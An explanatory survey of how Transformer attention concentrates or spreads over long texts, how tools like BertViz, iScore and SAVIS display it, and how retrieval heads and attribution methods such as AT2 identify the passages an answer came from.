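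Trained models often concentrate their attention. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) examined Llama-3-8B on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, made from pieces of Wikipedia articles. In most heads, a small number of keys received 75% of the last token's attention. Attention was most spread out in the first layer.

The study also measured entropy, which is the sum of −w ln w over all the weights w in a row. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln n if n tokens share it evenly, so e^entropy gives the number of tokens in an equally concentrated even spread. The researchers then let each head use only its highest-scoring keys, and recorded what share of the keys the model needed to reach 95% of its normal performance:

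| Task | Average entropy | Equivalent even spread | Keys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted sentence | 1.93 | 7 tokens | 0.001% |
| Tracking variables | 2.11 | 8 tokens | 0.11% |
| Answering questions | 2.27 | 10 tokens | 0.23% |
| Finding several planted sentences | 2.33 | 10 tokens | 0.27% |
| Counting words | 2.68 | 15 tokens | 8.87% |

Attention spread evenly over 8,000 tokens would have an entropy of 9.0. The correlation between entropy and the number of keys needed was 0.85, but it was calculated from five tasks and depends heavily on word counting, which requires information from all over the text.

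Ten keys per head were enough to find a planted sentence among a million tokens every time. When a head keeps only ten keys, softmax rescales their weights to sum to 1, so this result shows that the right keys had some of the highest scores, but not that they had large weights in the full map. Attention sinks can also lower entropy, since a head with three-quarters of its weight on the first token needs only that token to reach 75% of its total weight.

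Attention was also highly concentrated in later measurements, though less extremely. In *Adamas* (2025), 256 selected tokens received 89% of the attention, averaged over six datasets. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), 2,048 tokens, one-sixteenth of the text, received about 80%. These averages hide large differences. In *DisSparse* (2026), Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh found that the number of important tokens in Llama-3.1-8B varied widely between layers, heads and steps of the same answer. They cite an earlier finding that any fixed number of tokens misses the intended share of attention in over 20% of heads.

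Attention can appear more concentrated in longer texts. *FlexPrefill* (2025) reports that the same Llama model could ignore a larger share of a 256,000-token input than of a 64,000-token one. This is compatible with dispersion, because the smaller share that remains can still contain more tokens. For example, 5% of 64,000 is 3,200, while 3% of 256,000 is 7,680.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models trained on sequences of different lengths and found that training on longer sequences gave lower entropy at every length tested. The theorem's limits on scores apply to a single trained model, but another model can learn larger leads if its training requires them.

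### Beyond the training length

Dispersion is easier to see when a text is much longer than those the model was trained on. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The average entropy of its attention rose from 4.44 at that length to 7.07 at 65,536 tokens, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 85 tokens and then over nearly 1,200. The model's accuracy at finding a planted sentence fell from 100% to 1%.

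More tokens are only part of the cause. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read 256 documents at a time and give the code of the one that answers a question. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In the six heads most responsible for the search in one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018.

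The odds (the relevant document's attention divided by all the rest) fell 2,800-fold. If the scores had stayed the same, a collection 20 times as large would have lowered the odds only 20-fold, leaving the relevant document a share of about 0.2. The other factor of 140 came from a drop in its score compared with the others. In this model, documents attend only to themselves, so adding other documents hardly changes their keys. The query must have changed instead, probably because earlier layers had mixed more irrelevant text into it. Veličković and colleagues had suggested that dispersion in one layer could speed up dispersion in the next.

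A bright cell can therefore fade in a longer text either because the scores are unchanged but attention is divided among more items, or because the cell's score has fallen relative to the others. A logarithmic colour scale separates these cases, because the differences between cells in the same row change only in the second.

Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no training on this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. Gollapudi and colleagues could not inspect its attention, so the cause may be different.

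### Scaling scores with length

The lead a key needs to get half the attention grows like ln n, so one remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. Suppose the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens and 2 at a million. A lead of 10 becomes 20, and the key's weight rises from 0.96 to 0.998. But a lead of 5 becomes 10, and that key's weight falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The weight rises if the key's lead at 1,000 tokens is above 6.9, the lead that gives half the attention at that length, and falls if it is below.

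*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model in which all pairs of different tokens are about equally similar. If the factor is a small multiple of ln n, attention becomes almost even and the tokens' vectors move closer together. If it is a large multiple, each token attends only to itself. In between, tokens can attend to a small part of the text. Chen and colleagues say this explains why Qwen models scale their scores with ln n. They also cite YaRN, a method for extending models to longer texts, as support, but its factor grows with the square of ln n, which would eventually be too large according to their theorem.

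The right factor depends on how close the competing scores are. A sequel, *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), treats the keys as random points on a sphere in d dimensions. A longer text then contains keys closer to the query, so the factor has to grow like n^(2/(d − 1)) to single out a few of them. In three dimensions, this is proportional to n. The largest-item task would need the same growth if scores rise steadily with priority, because the gaps between its scores shrink like 1/n. With 64 dimensions, the factor grows by only about 25% between 1,000 and a million tokens, while ln n doubles.

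In the largest-item task, Veličković and colleagues sharpened the weights by lowering the temperature when they were spread out. This raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. The gains may have been small because the wrong item sometimes had the highest score, in which case sharpening would put even more weight on it.

Hu and colleagues had much better results. Without retraining, they multiplied their model's queries by a factor that stayed at 1 up to 8,192 tokens and rose to 1.21 at 65,536. This halved the change in entropy and raised accuracy on the planted sentence at that length from 1% to 100%. The model was almost certainly scoring the right tokens highly already, or such a small change to the scores would not have helped this much. On a harder task that required following chains of variables, accuracy reached only 21%.

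Gollapudi and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17% by training it with scores scaled by the logarithm of the number of documents. The relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the heads they measured. Evidently, a model can make some use of a document whose cells would look black on an ordinary attention map.

### Weights of exactly zero

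Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. For a score z, the weight is

max((α − 1)z − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is whatever number makes the weights sum to 1. Values of α close to 1 give nearly the same weights as softmax, and larger values give more zeros. With α = 1.5 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, τ is about 0.09, so the lowest score falls below the threshold:

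| Score | Softmax | Softmax with 1,000 more zero scores | α-entmax | α-entmax with 1,000 more zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Vasylenko and colleagues proved that adding a token whose score is below a threshold leaves all the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax. The entropy of the weights is at most the logarithm of the number of tokens above the threshold. A reader can also safely ignore the zero cells, as with cells beyond a learned span. But if many of the added tokens score above the threshold, the weights still spread out.

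The threshold can also remove tokens that the model needs, so Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn how to scale its scores with the length of the text. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model recalled paired items with 95.3% accuracy in sequences of 65,000 tokens. This task was artificial. α-entmax also doesn't help with reading the maps of existing softmax models, because a model normally has to be trained with it.

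*DashAttention* (2026) uses α-entmax to select which blocks of text a model attends to. When Hu and colleagues tested this design, its accuracy on the planted sentence fell from 85% at 8,192 tokens to 13% at 32,768. The design can select more blocks as the text gets longer, and its entropy rose considerably.

Another design, Native Sparse Attention, limits each query to a fixed number of blocks. This kept entropy almost constant, but accuracy still fell from 89% to 25%. Attention stayed about as concentrated as before, but often on the wrong text. At 65,536 tokens, only 10% of the planted sentences were in a block that any part of the model ranked first. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) similarly found that sharper attention did not fully explain why models with fewer, wider heads were better at finding information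 in long texts.

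## Three tools for displaying attention over documents

Many programs for displaying a Transformer's attention work best on single sentences. Vig (2019) introduced BertViz in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. The program prints a text in two columns and draws a line from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. Another view shows a thumbnail of every head's map, 384 for the larger version of BERT. Vig's examples are texts like "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", which need a few dozen lines per head. A text of 2,000 tokens would need about two million per head. Vig warns in the BertViz documentation that the program may run slowly on very long inputs.

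*Dodrio* (2021) describes a program that helps a user choose among BERT's 144 heads. It draws each head as a circle, which is larger if the head tends to concentrate its attention. The colour depends on how closely the head follows the grammar of the text or the meaning of its words. When the user picks a circle, the program shows that head's weights as lines between words, and the user can hide the weak ones. This makes interesting heads easier to find, but the user still has to look at individual tokens.

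A tool for longer documents has to leave out or combine most of the weights. Of the three tools below, one keeps only strong links, another displays a single token's weights at a time, and the third merges tokens into sentences.

### A paragraph in one row

*Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) displays the attention of a model that answers questions about a paragraph. The model computes a weight for each question word paired with each paragraph word. The paragraph is hard to read on an ordinary heat map of these weights because each of its words is a separate row or column label.

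One tool prints the question and the paragraph as normal text, with two rows of small cells between them, one for each text's words. The colour of a paragraph cell reflects the largest attention weight between its word and any question word. A line joins two cells if the weight between their words is above 0.5, and the line is orange if the words are the same. Pointing at a question word hides all links except that word's. In one example, pointing at "when" leaves links to dates and prepositions in the paragraph.

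Since "when" has several links above 0.5, the weights can't sum to 1 over the paragraph. They probably sum to 1 over the question's words, so a longer paragraph doesn't dilute them. In a Transformer that reads the question and paragraph as one sequence, attention would spread over more tokens as the text grew, and more links would fall below a fixed threshold.

Dong and colleagues asked 61 students to rate four displays from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing which was the new one:

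| Criterion | Highlighted text | Heat map | Lines between words | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 2.74 | 2.09 | 3.39 | 3.88 |
| Overview | 2.30 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 4.09 |
| Matching words across texts | 1.57 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.26 |

They compared the new display with the runner-up on each criterion. The difference was significant for readability and overview but not for matching (p = 0.10). The reported number of participants, 61, is probably wrong, though this doesn't change which display did best. The printed degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of ratings, range from 123 to 134, but two groups of 61 ratings allow at most 120. Whole-number ratings from 61 people also can't produce the printed average of 2.087. Both that average (144/69) and the test results fit 69 people. Because every student rated all four displays, a test for paired ratings would have been more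 suitable.

A more serious weakness is that the students rated each display after a short demonstration and didn't have to use it to find anything out. The design also limits text length. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a 150-word paragraph gets cells about 13 pixels wide, but a 2,000-word text gets less than one pixel per cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested grouping the tokens.

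### One token at a time

Coscia, Holmes and colleagues (2024) built *iScore*, a tool for engineers who train models to score students' summaries of textbook passages. The models are Longformers, in which most tokens attend only to others within a window. Each model reads the passage and summary together, up to 4,096 tokens. With a window of 256 tokens, a passage and summary totaling 700 tokens produce about 26 million attention weights across 144 heads, and the longest inputs produce over 150 million.

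In iScore, the user selects one token, one layer and one head, and sees only the weights from that token. The text is printed normally, and the other tokens are underlined in a shade of purple that depends on their weight. Two heat maps show how the selected token's attention varies across layers and heads, and a slider moves the selection through the text. The tool doesn't have to merge tokens, so the user can see exact weights. But each view shows only one row of one map, and the longest inputs have about 590,000 such rows.

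In a month-long trial with three engineers, one used this design to find a problem in one of the models. In the last layers, the dark underlines stayed close to whichever token was selected and faded with distance. As the engineer moved the slider, the attention window moved across the text. Only the token from which the model computes its score attended to the whole text. The engineer had expected the entire summary to do so, so they changed the setting and retrained the model. The retrained model predicted 82% of the variation in human scores, up from 79%.

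The attention display was unusually helpful here because the pattern of high weights pointed to a setting that the engineer could look up and change. Other patterns were harder to interpret. One engineer complained of "a consistent noise in the attention" and didn't know which weights were significant. Another saw that punctuation received high weights in the last layers. Removing the punctuation lowered the scores drastically, so the model did depend on it in this case.

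All three engineers thought that another iScore feature, ablation, helped them most to trust a model. It removes or replaces parts of a summary and shows how much the score changes. With some models, removing the first sentence lowered the score by up to 90%. The engineers had helped Coscia and colleagues design iScore, so they may view it more favorably than new users would, but they still preferred ablation to attention.

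### From 2,233 tokens to 50 sentences

*A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAVIS, a tool whose attention map has one row and one column per sentence. The paper's main example is a Wikipedia article on computational linguistics with 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences. Its map shrinks from about five million cells to 2,500, each covering about 2,000 pairs of tokens. The user can point at a cell to read the two sentences it represents, or open the token weights between them in BertViz.

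To fill a cell, SAVIS takes the maximum weight in three steps:

1. For each head position and each pair of tokens, it keeps the largest weight from any layer.
2. It keeps the largest of these values among all the pairs of tokens in the two sentences.
3. It keeps the largest of the results across the heads.

The steps can be done in any order, and the result is the largest weight between the two sentences anywhere in the model. The printed formula also multiplies the weights by the values, which must be a mistake because it would produce vectors instead of single numbers.

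Seo and colleagues say the method reduces the complexity from n² for n tokens to m² for m sentences. This is true of what the user sees, but the model must still compute every token weight, which the *SAVIS* software takes as input. For the Wikipedia article, a model with 144 heads would produce 718 million weights, or about 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A text ten times as long would produce 144 gigabytes of weights before SAVIS could reduce them to a small map.

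### Maximum or mean

Suppose we have two pairs of sentences and each sentence has 30 tokens, so each pair has 900 links between the tokens of its two sentences. In the first pair, one link has a weight of 0.6 and the other 899 are close to zero. In the second, all 900 links have a weight of 0.002.

| Summary | One strong link | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Mean | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
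| Average share of a token's attention | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The pair with the strong link scores 300 times higher by maximum but three times lower by mean than the evenly spread pair. The last row shows the total weight that each token of the later sentence gives to the earlier sentence, averaged over the 30 tokens. The evenly spread pair also scores three times higher by this measure.

The maximum is better for finding a copied name or number, which may depend on one link in one head. Averaging a link with weight 0.6 over 144 heads would reduce it to 0.004, and averaging over token pairs would reduce it further. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum to preserve such signals. The mean is better for finding a sentence that many tokens attend to weakly, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses it to compare sentences in reasoning traces.

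The mean and the maximum both depend on sentence length. If the earlier sentence had 30 more tokens that received no attention, the mean would fall by half, even though the sentence's total attention would be unchanged. The maximum tends to be higher for long sentences because they have more token pairs, and so more chances of a large weight. Adding tokens that receive no attention doesn't lower the average share. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this share to score passages, separately for each head.

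A maximum can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the sentences say. Vig's examples include a GPT-2 head in which each word attends to the word before it. At the first token of a sentence, such a head puts its weight on the last token of the previous sentence, so the maximum between neighbouring sentences is close to 1 throughout the text. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a model explains its reasoning in one sentence and gives a rating in the next, with a score of 1.00000 between the two. They concluded that the reasoning had influenced the rating. It may well have, but a head like the one Vig describes would produce a similar score between any two neighbouring sentences. An attention sink at the first token can also brighten the whole column for the opening sentence, whatever that sentence says.

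A low maximum can also mislead, because small weights spread over many tokens can add up. One model rated a comment in "strong support" of an environmental law as showing no trust. At the step that produced the rating, the comment's opening sentence scored only 0.06, meaning that no head gave more than 6% of its attention to any one token in it. But 30 weights of 0.03 would add up to 90% of a token's attention, and the sentence would score only 0.03.

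Averages can still be informative for much larger units. *Attention Flows* (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 summarise whole novels, then averaged the attention from each summary sentence to each chapter. In 63% of cases, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the sentence summarised. Accuracy was better than chance for novels of every length, but fell as the novels got longer.

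### Multiplying the maps of successive layers

SAVIS treats a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and a weight of 0.6 in the last layer as equivalent. In the last layer, however, the vector at each position already contains information from many other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens:

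1. Average the maps of all the heads in each layer to get one map W per layer.
2. Replace W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This allows for the fact that a Transformer layer adds the attention output to the vector already at that position.
3. Multiply these tables together, from the last layer down to the first.

In an example with three tokens, A, B and C, and two layers, B gives 0.8 of its first-layer attention to A and 0.2 to itself, and C attends only to itself. In the second layer, C gives 0.6 to B and 0.4 to itself. After step 2, these weights become 0.4 from B to A, 0.3 from C to B and 0.7 from C to itself. C's rollout weight on A is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, although C never attended to A directly. Its weights on B and on itself are 0.18 and 0.7, so the row still sums to 1.

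Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In the last layer, this change had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69. For a small version of BERT that classified sentence sentiment, they compared attention with gradients instead. The correlations in the last layer were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

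Rollout takes a lot of computation for long texts. Multiplying two full n × n tables takes n³ multiplications, or about 11 billion per layer for the 2,233-token article. Abnar and Zuidema say the computation per layer is proportional to n², which is right only if the user follows a single position back through the layers. That would take about five million multiplications per layer for the same article.

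Rollout also favours early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first one 46.7% of its attention in each layer, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured in their model without gates. Step 2 halves this to 23.35%. After 12 layers, 0.7665¹², or about 4%, of the weight remains on other tokens. Rollout would then attribute 96% of every output to the first token, even if its values contributed almost nothing.

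*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model and tested how well it highlighted the relevant words in question-answering passages. Rollout scored 23.1 out of 100 for precision, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention on parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

Even without a backward-looking design, the rows of a rollout map can become almost identical as layers accumulate. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with a coefficient equal to half the total difference between the two least similar rows. If it is 0.05, every row differs from the average row by less than 0.1 in total. The map is then close to a single list of weights, which shows which tokens receive attention overall but hardly distinguishes between the tokens that give it. In their models, which predict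 a person's age from blood measurements and similar data, the rows became more alike with depth. They note that rollout leaves out the values and the feed-forward parts of the model, and they don't treat it as a faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Finding errors in an hour

Seo and colleagues tested SAVIS on a practical task. A model had rated 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews for trust, satisfaction, commitment and a sense of shared control. Twenty participants spent 60 minutes on each dataset looking for errors and revising the model's prompt. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the comments and the second is for the reviews:

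| Display | Errors found | Minutes per error | Prompt revisions | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.1 / 83.1 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.3 / 83.7 |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.8 / 84.5 |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.5 / 85.0 |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.8 / 87.7 |

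The initial accuracy was 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews. SAVIS did clearly better than BertViz, but its lead over Dodrio was only 0.3 or 0.4 errors. SAVIS and BertViz together did best, which makes sense because a user can find two sentences with SAVIS and then look at the words in BertViz. The times add little information, since they are roughly 60 minutes divided by the number of errors.

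Seo and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much participants varied, so the small differences may be due to chance. They also don't explain how they assigned participants to the tools. If the same participants used several tools on the same texts, practice could have affected the results.

Each of the 40 detailed accuracies, one for each display, dataset and type of rating, may be an average of only two results. Every one corresponds to a whole or half number of texts, such as 197.5 of the 230 reviews. Averages over 20 people would almost never all come out this way.

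It is also unclear what counted as an error. At the start, the model gave the wrong trust rating to 22 of the 100 comments, yet participants without a display found an average of only 1.5 errors in an hour. They were probably looking for recurring causes of mistakes. One such cause was reviews like "I would have given 5 stars if...", which the model took as praise.

### Whether a useful display is a faithful one

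Participants who find more errors with SAVIS have a good reason to use it, but a display can direct them to sentences worth reading even if those sentences had little effect on the model. A person who rereads a conditional complaint, for example, may notice the problem without learning anything about the model's attention. To test whether the attention weights themselves help, researchers could give some participants the same display with the weights shuffled between sentences. If those participants found just as many errors, the benefit would come from the layout or from closer reading. Seo and colleagues didn't include this control and compared SAVIS only with having no display.

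In a separate case study, public relations practitioners noticed the score of 0.06 for the supportive opening sentence, then told the model to reason step by step before rating. Together with their other prompt changes, this raised accuracy on the comments from 77.5% to 94%. But step-by-step reasoning often helps with tasks like this, so the improvement doesn't confirm that too little attention to the opening sentence had caused the mistakes.

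Users' opinions are an even weaker guide, because they depend on how the weights are drawn. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 1,000 article abstracts with words highlighted according to attention weights from the model's last layer, averaged over heads. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighting's helpfulness at 2.58 out of 5 when it appeared as background colour and 1.75 as bars under the words. The bars scored lower even though they showed the same kind of weights and are easier to compare precisely. Dong and colleagues' ratings could likewise reflect a more attractive layout.

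A test of faithfulness has to involve the model's output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop, which is how much the log-probability of the original answer falls when the k highest-scoring passages are removed from the input. If removing the three sentences that SAVIS scores highest lowered the log-probability by 4, the original answer would be about 55 times less likely. Removing three random sentences of similar length would provide a comparison. This test would also show whether the maximum or the mean is the better summary for a given model.

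The answer may not apply to other models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention-based scores identified the important passages accurately for some language models and very inaccurately for others. Seo and colleagues evaluated SAVIS mainly with Google's Gemma models, so its display might be more or less faithful with other models.

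## Finding the passage an answer came from

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher plants the sentence that the model has to find, so they know in advance which cells of the attention map should be bright. Researchers have used the test to identify retrieval heads, which attend to the part of the text the model is copying. In ordinary documents nobody knows the right sentence in advance, and several newer methods combine the attention of many heads to identify the passages an answer came from.

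### The planted sentence

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The researcher inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. A common needle is the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researcher then repeats the test with different text lengths and needle depths.

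Suppose a model with 1,024 heads copies a ten-token needle from a text of 50,000 tokens. The ten rows for the answer contain about 512 million weights across all heads. If a head is copying, its brightest cell in each row should be on the matching token of the needle, so the researcher needs to check only 10,240 cells, one per row in each head.

The needle must also be something the model doesn't already know, because otherwise a correct answer could come from training. The two cases are hard to separate afterwards. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), scores from several methods for identifying source passages predicted no better than chance whether the model had relied on the text or on its own knowledge.

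*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses this test, with a seven-digit number as the needle in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the length used in pretraining. An ordinary model with full attention found the number 49.7% of the time. A model whose attention reached back only 256 tokens found it 14.3% of the time, or 99.4% with an added component for copying from the input.

### Counting copies

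Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first described retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Each time the model generates a token of the needle, they find the head's brightest cell in the row for that step. The head gets credit if that cell's column is inside the needle and holds the token being generated. The retrieval score is the number of needle tokens copied this way, divided by the length of the needle.

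Here is an example with a needle of six tokens:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's brightest cell is | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | First token of the text | No |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| in | "in" elsewhere in the text | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | No |

The head's score is 3/6 = 0.5. Only the position of the brightest cell counts, so dispersion doesn't lower the score as long as the right cell is still the brightest. But an attention sink can lower it, because a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the first token and 0.4 on the right word gets no credit.

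Wu and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5) with 6 to 34 billion parameters, plus Mixtral, which combines several smaller networks. They ran 600 tests per model, using every combination of three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. About 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% never copied anything.

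A head with an average score of 0.1 may copy the whole needle in one test out of ten, or a tenth of it in every test. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In a Llama 2 model adapted to inputs of 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one in every test.

Further training hardly changed which heads did the copying. Head scores in the original models correlated with those in their adapted versions at 0.84 to 0.91. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this means little because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

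### Removing the retrieval heads

In the final version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the adapted Llama model scored 63.6 on the needle test after its top 20 retrieval heads were removed, and 94.7 after 20 random heads were removed instead. With about 50 retrieval heads removed, all three models in this experiment scored below 50.

With some of the retrieval heads removed, the model often recalled only part of the needle, such as the park but not the sandwich. With more removed, it invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, so this pattern could serve as a warning. But the heads can be active on the wrong sentence, so activity alone doesn't show that an answer is right.

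Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on questions about recent news articles. It scored 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads removed and 56.7 with 50 random heads removed. With 100 removed, the scores were 32.3 and 55.4. Removing random heads did more damage on school maths problems that the model solved step by step than on the news questions. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 45.1% to 2.0% without 100 retrieval heads and to 21.3% without 100 random heads. Part of the damage in such tasks therefore comes from removing that many heads, whatever their type.

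*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also found retrieval heads in newer models, counting 42 in a Llama 2 model and 47 in a Llama 3.1 model. If these are the smallest versions, which have 1,024 heads each, that is 4–5% of heads, in line with the original estimate.

### Different heads for different words

A list of retrieval heads describes their average behaviour. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked which heads were copying at each token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 were active at least once.

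They compared the 13 active heads with fixed lists of the heads that copied most often overall, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.35 for a list of 20 heads and 0.12 for a list of 100. They mistakenly concluded that fixed lists fail to cover the active heads, even when the lists are longer. If all 13 active heads were on the list of 100, the result would be only 13/100 = 0.13, so 0.12 means that the list contained nearly all of them. By the same arithmetic, the list of 20 contained about two-thirds.

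Lin and colleagues also removed the active heads at each step and had the model choose the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than removing the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list. Some of this difference is expected, since they chose the heads after seeing which ones pointed to the token in question. Still, a reader tracing one answer will miss some of the copying by watching only the top 20 heads.

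### Retrieval without copying

The retrieval score misses heads that find the right passage but help the model write a word other than the one they attend to. Suppose the needle says Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while the model writes "Yuki". The head gets no credit because the attended and written tokens differ.

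One remedy is to score each head by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant document, ignoring the output token, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) does. The decoding method in *DySCO* (2026) builds on these heads because they carry over well to different subjects and tasks.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) instead measures what a head adds to the answer. It multiplies each attention weight by how far the token's value, converted to the model's full width, pushes the output towards the correct answer. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. Weighting by the length of the values, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT,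 would not reliably separate these heads because it ignores direction.

To get a head's score, they added up its contributions from the needle and subtracted the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. They then removed the 50 highest-scoring heads from Qwen3-8B and tested it on needles that require some inference. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1:

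| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after removal |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Copying of inference needles | 0.337 |
| Copying of ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

More than half of the improvement over the copying score came from dropping the requirement that the tokens match, and the rest came from including the values. Including the values made little difference in two of the six models, and in Gemma-3-27B attention alone picked out more important heads.

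Gema and colleagues also removed heads that contributed to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and the scores stayed near normal. This test addressed the objection that removing heads that make the answer more likely must lower its probability, whether or not those heads retrieve anything. Removing the high-scoring heads also left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts almost intact.

Removing these heads also hurt ordinary copying in five of the six models, so they are not a separate system for inference. On questions that combine several paragraphs, removing the heads chosen by the original copying score hurt the Gemma and OLMo models more than removing these heads did. The needle texts in these experiments were only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so it is unclear whether the same heads matter in much longer texts.

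### Learning which heads to trust

Most attention heads don't retrieve information, so averaging over all of them adds a lot of noise. *RCStat* (2025) gives an example from one layer of a Llama model. The best head pointed precisely to the number in the answer, while the average over the layer's heads also marked unrelated tokens.

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much to rely on each head:

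1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half of the source tokens and measure the probability of the original answer. Do this 32 times.
3. For each head, add up the attention that the answer gives to each source.
4. Fit one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of hiding the sources.
5. For a new answer, multiply each head's attention by its coefficient and add the results to get a score for each passage.

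Suppose that a model has two heads and the answer came from passage A:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Plain average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The plain average picks the wrong passage because head 2 attends to B for some other reason. In a real example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked for a football player's shortest field goal and also listed all three distances. AT2 highlighted tokens related to the field goals, while the plain average gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

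Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with their earlier method, ContextCite. For each answer, ContextCite reruns the model with random parts of the text hidden, then fits one score per source. AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as ContextCite did with many such runs. It beat plain averaging throughout, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

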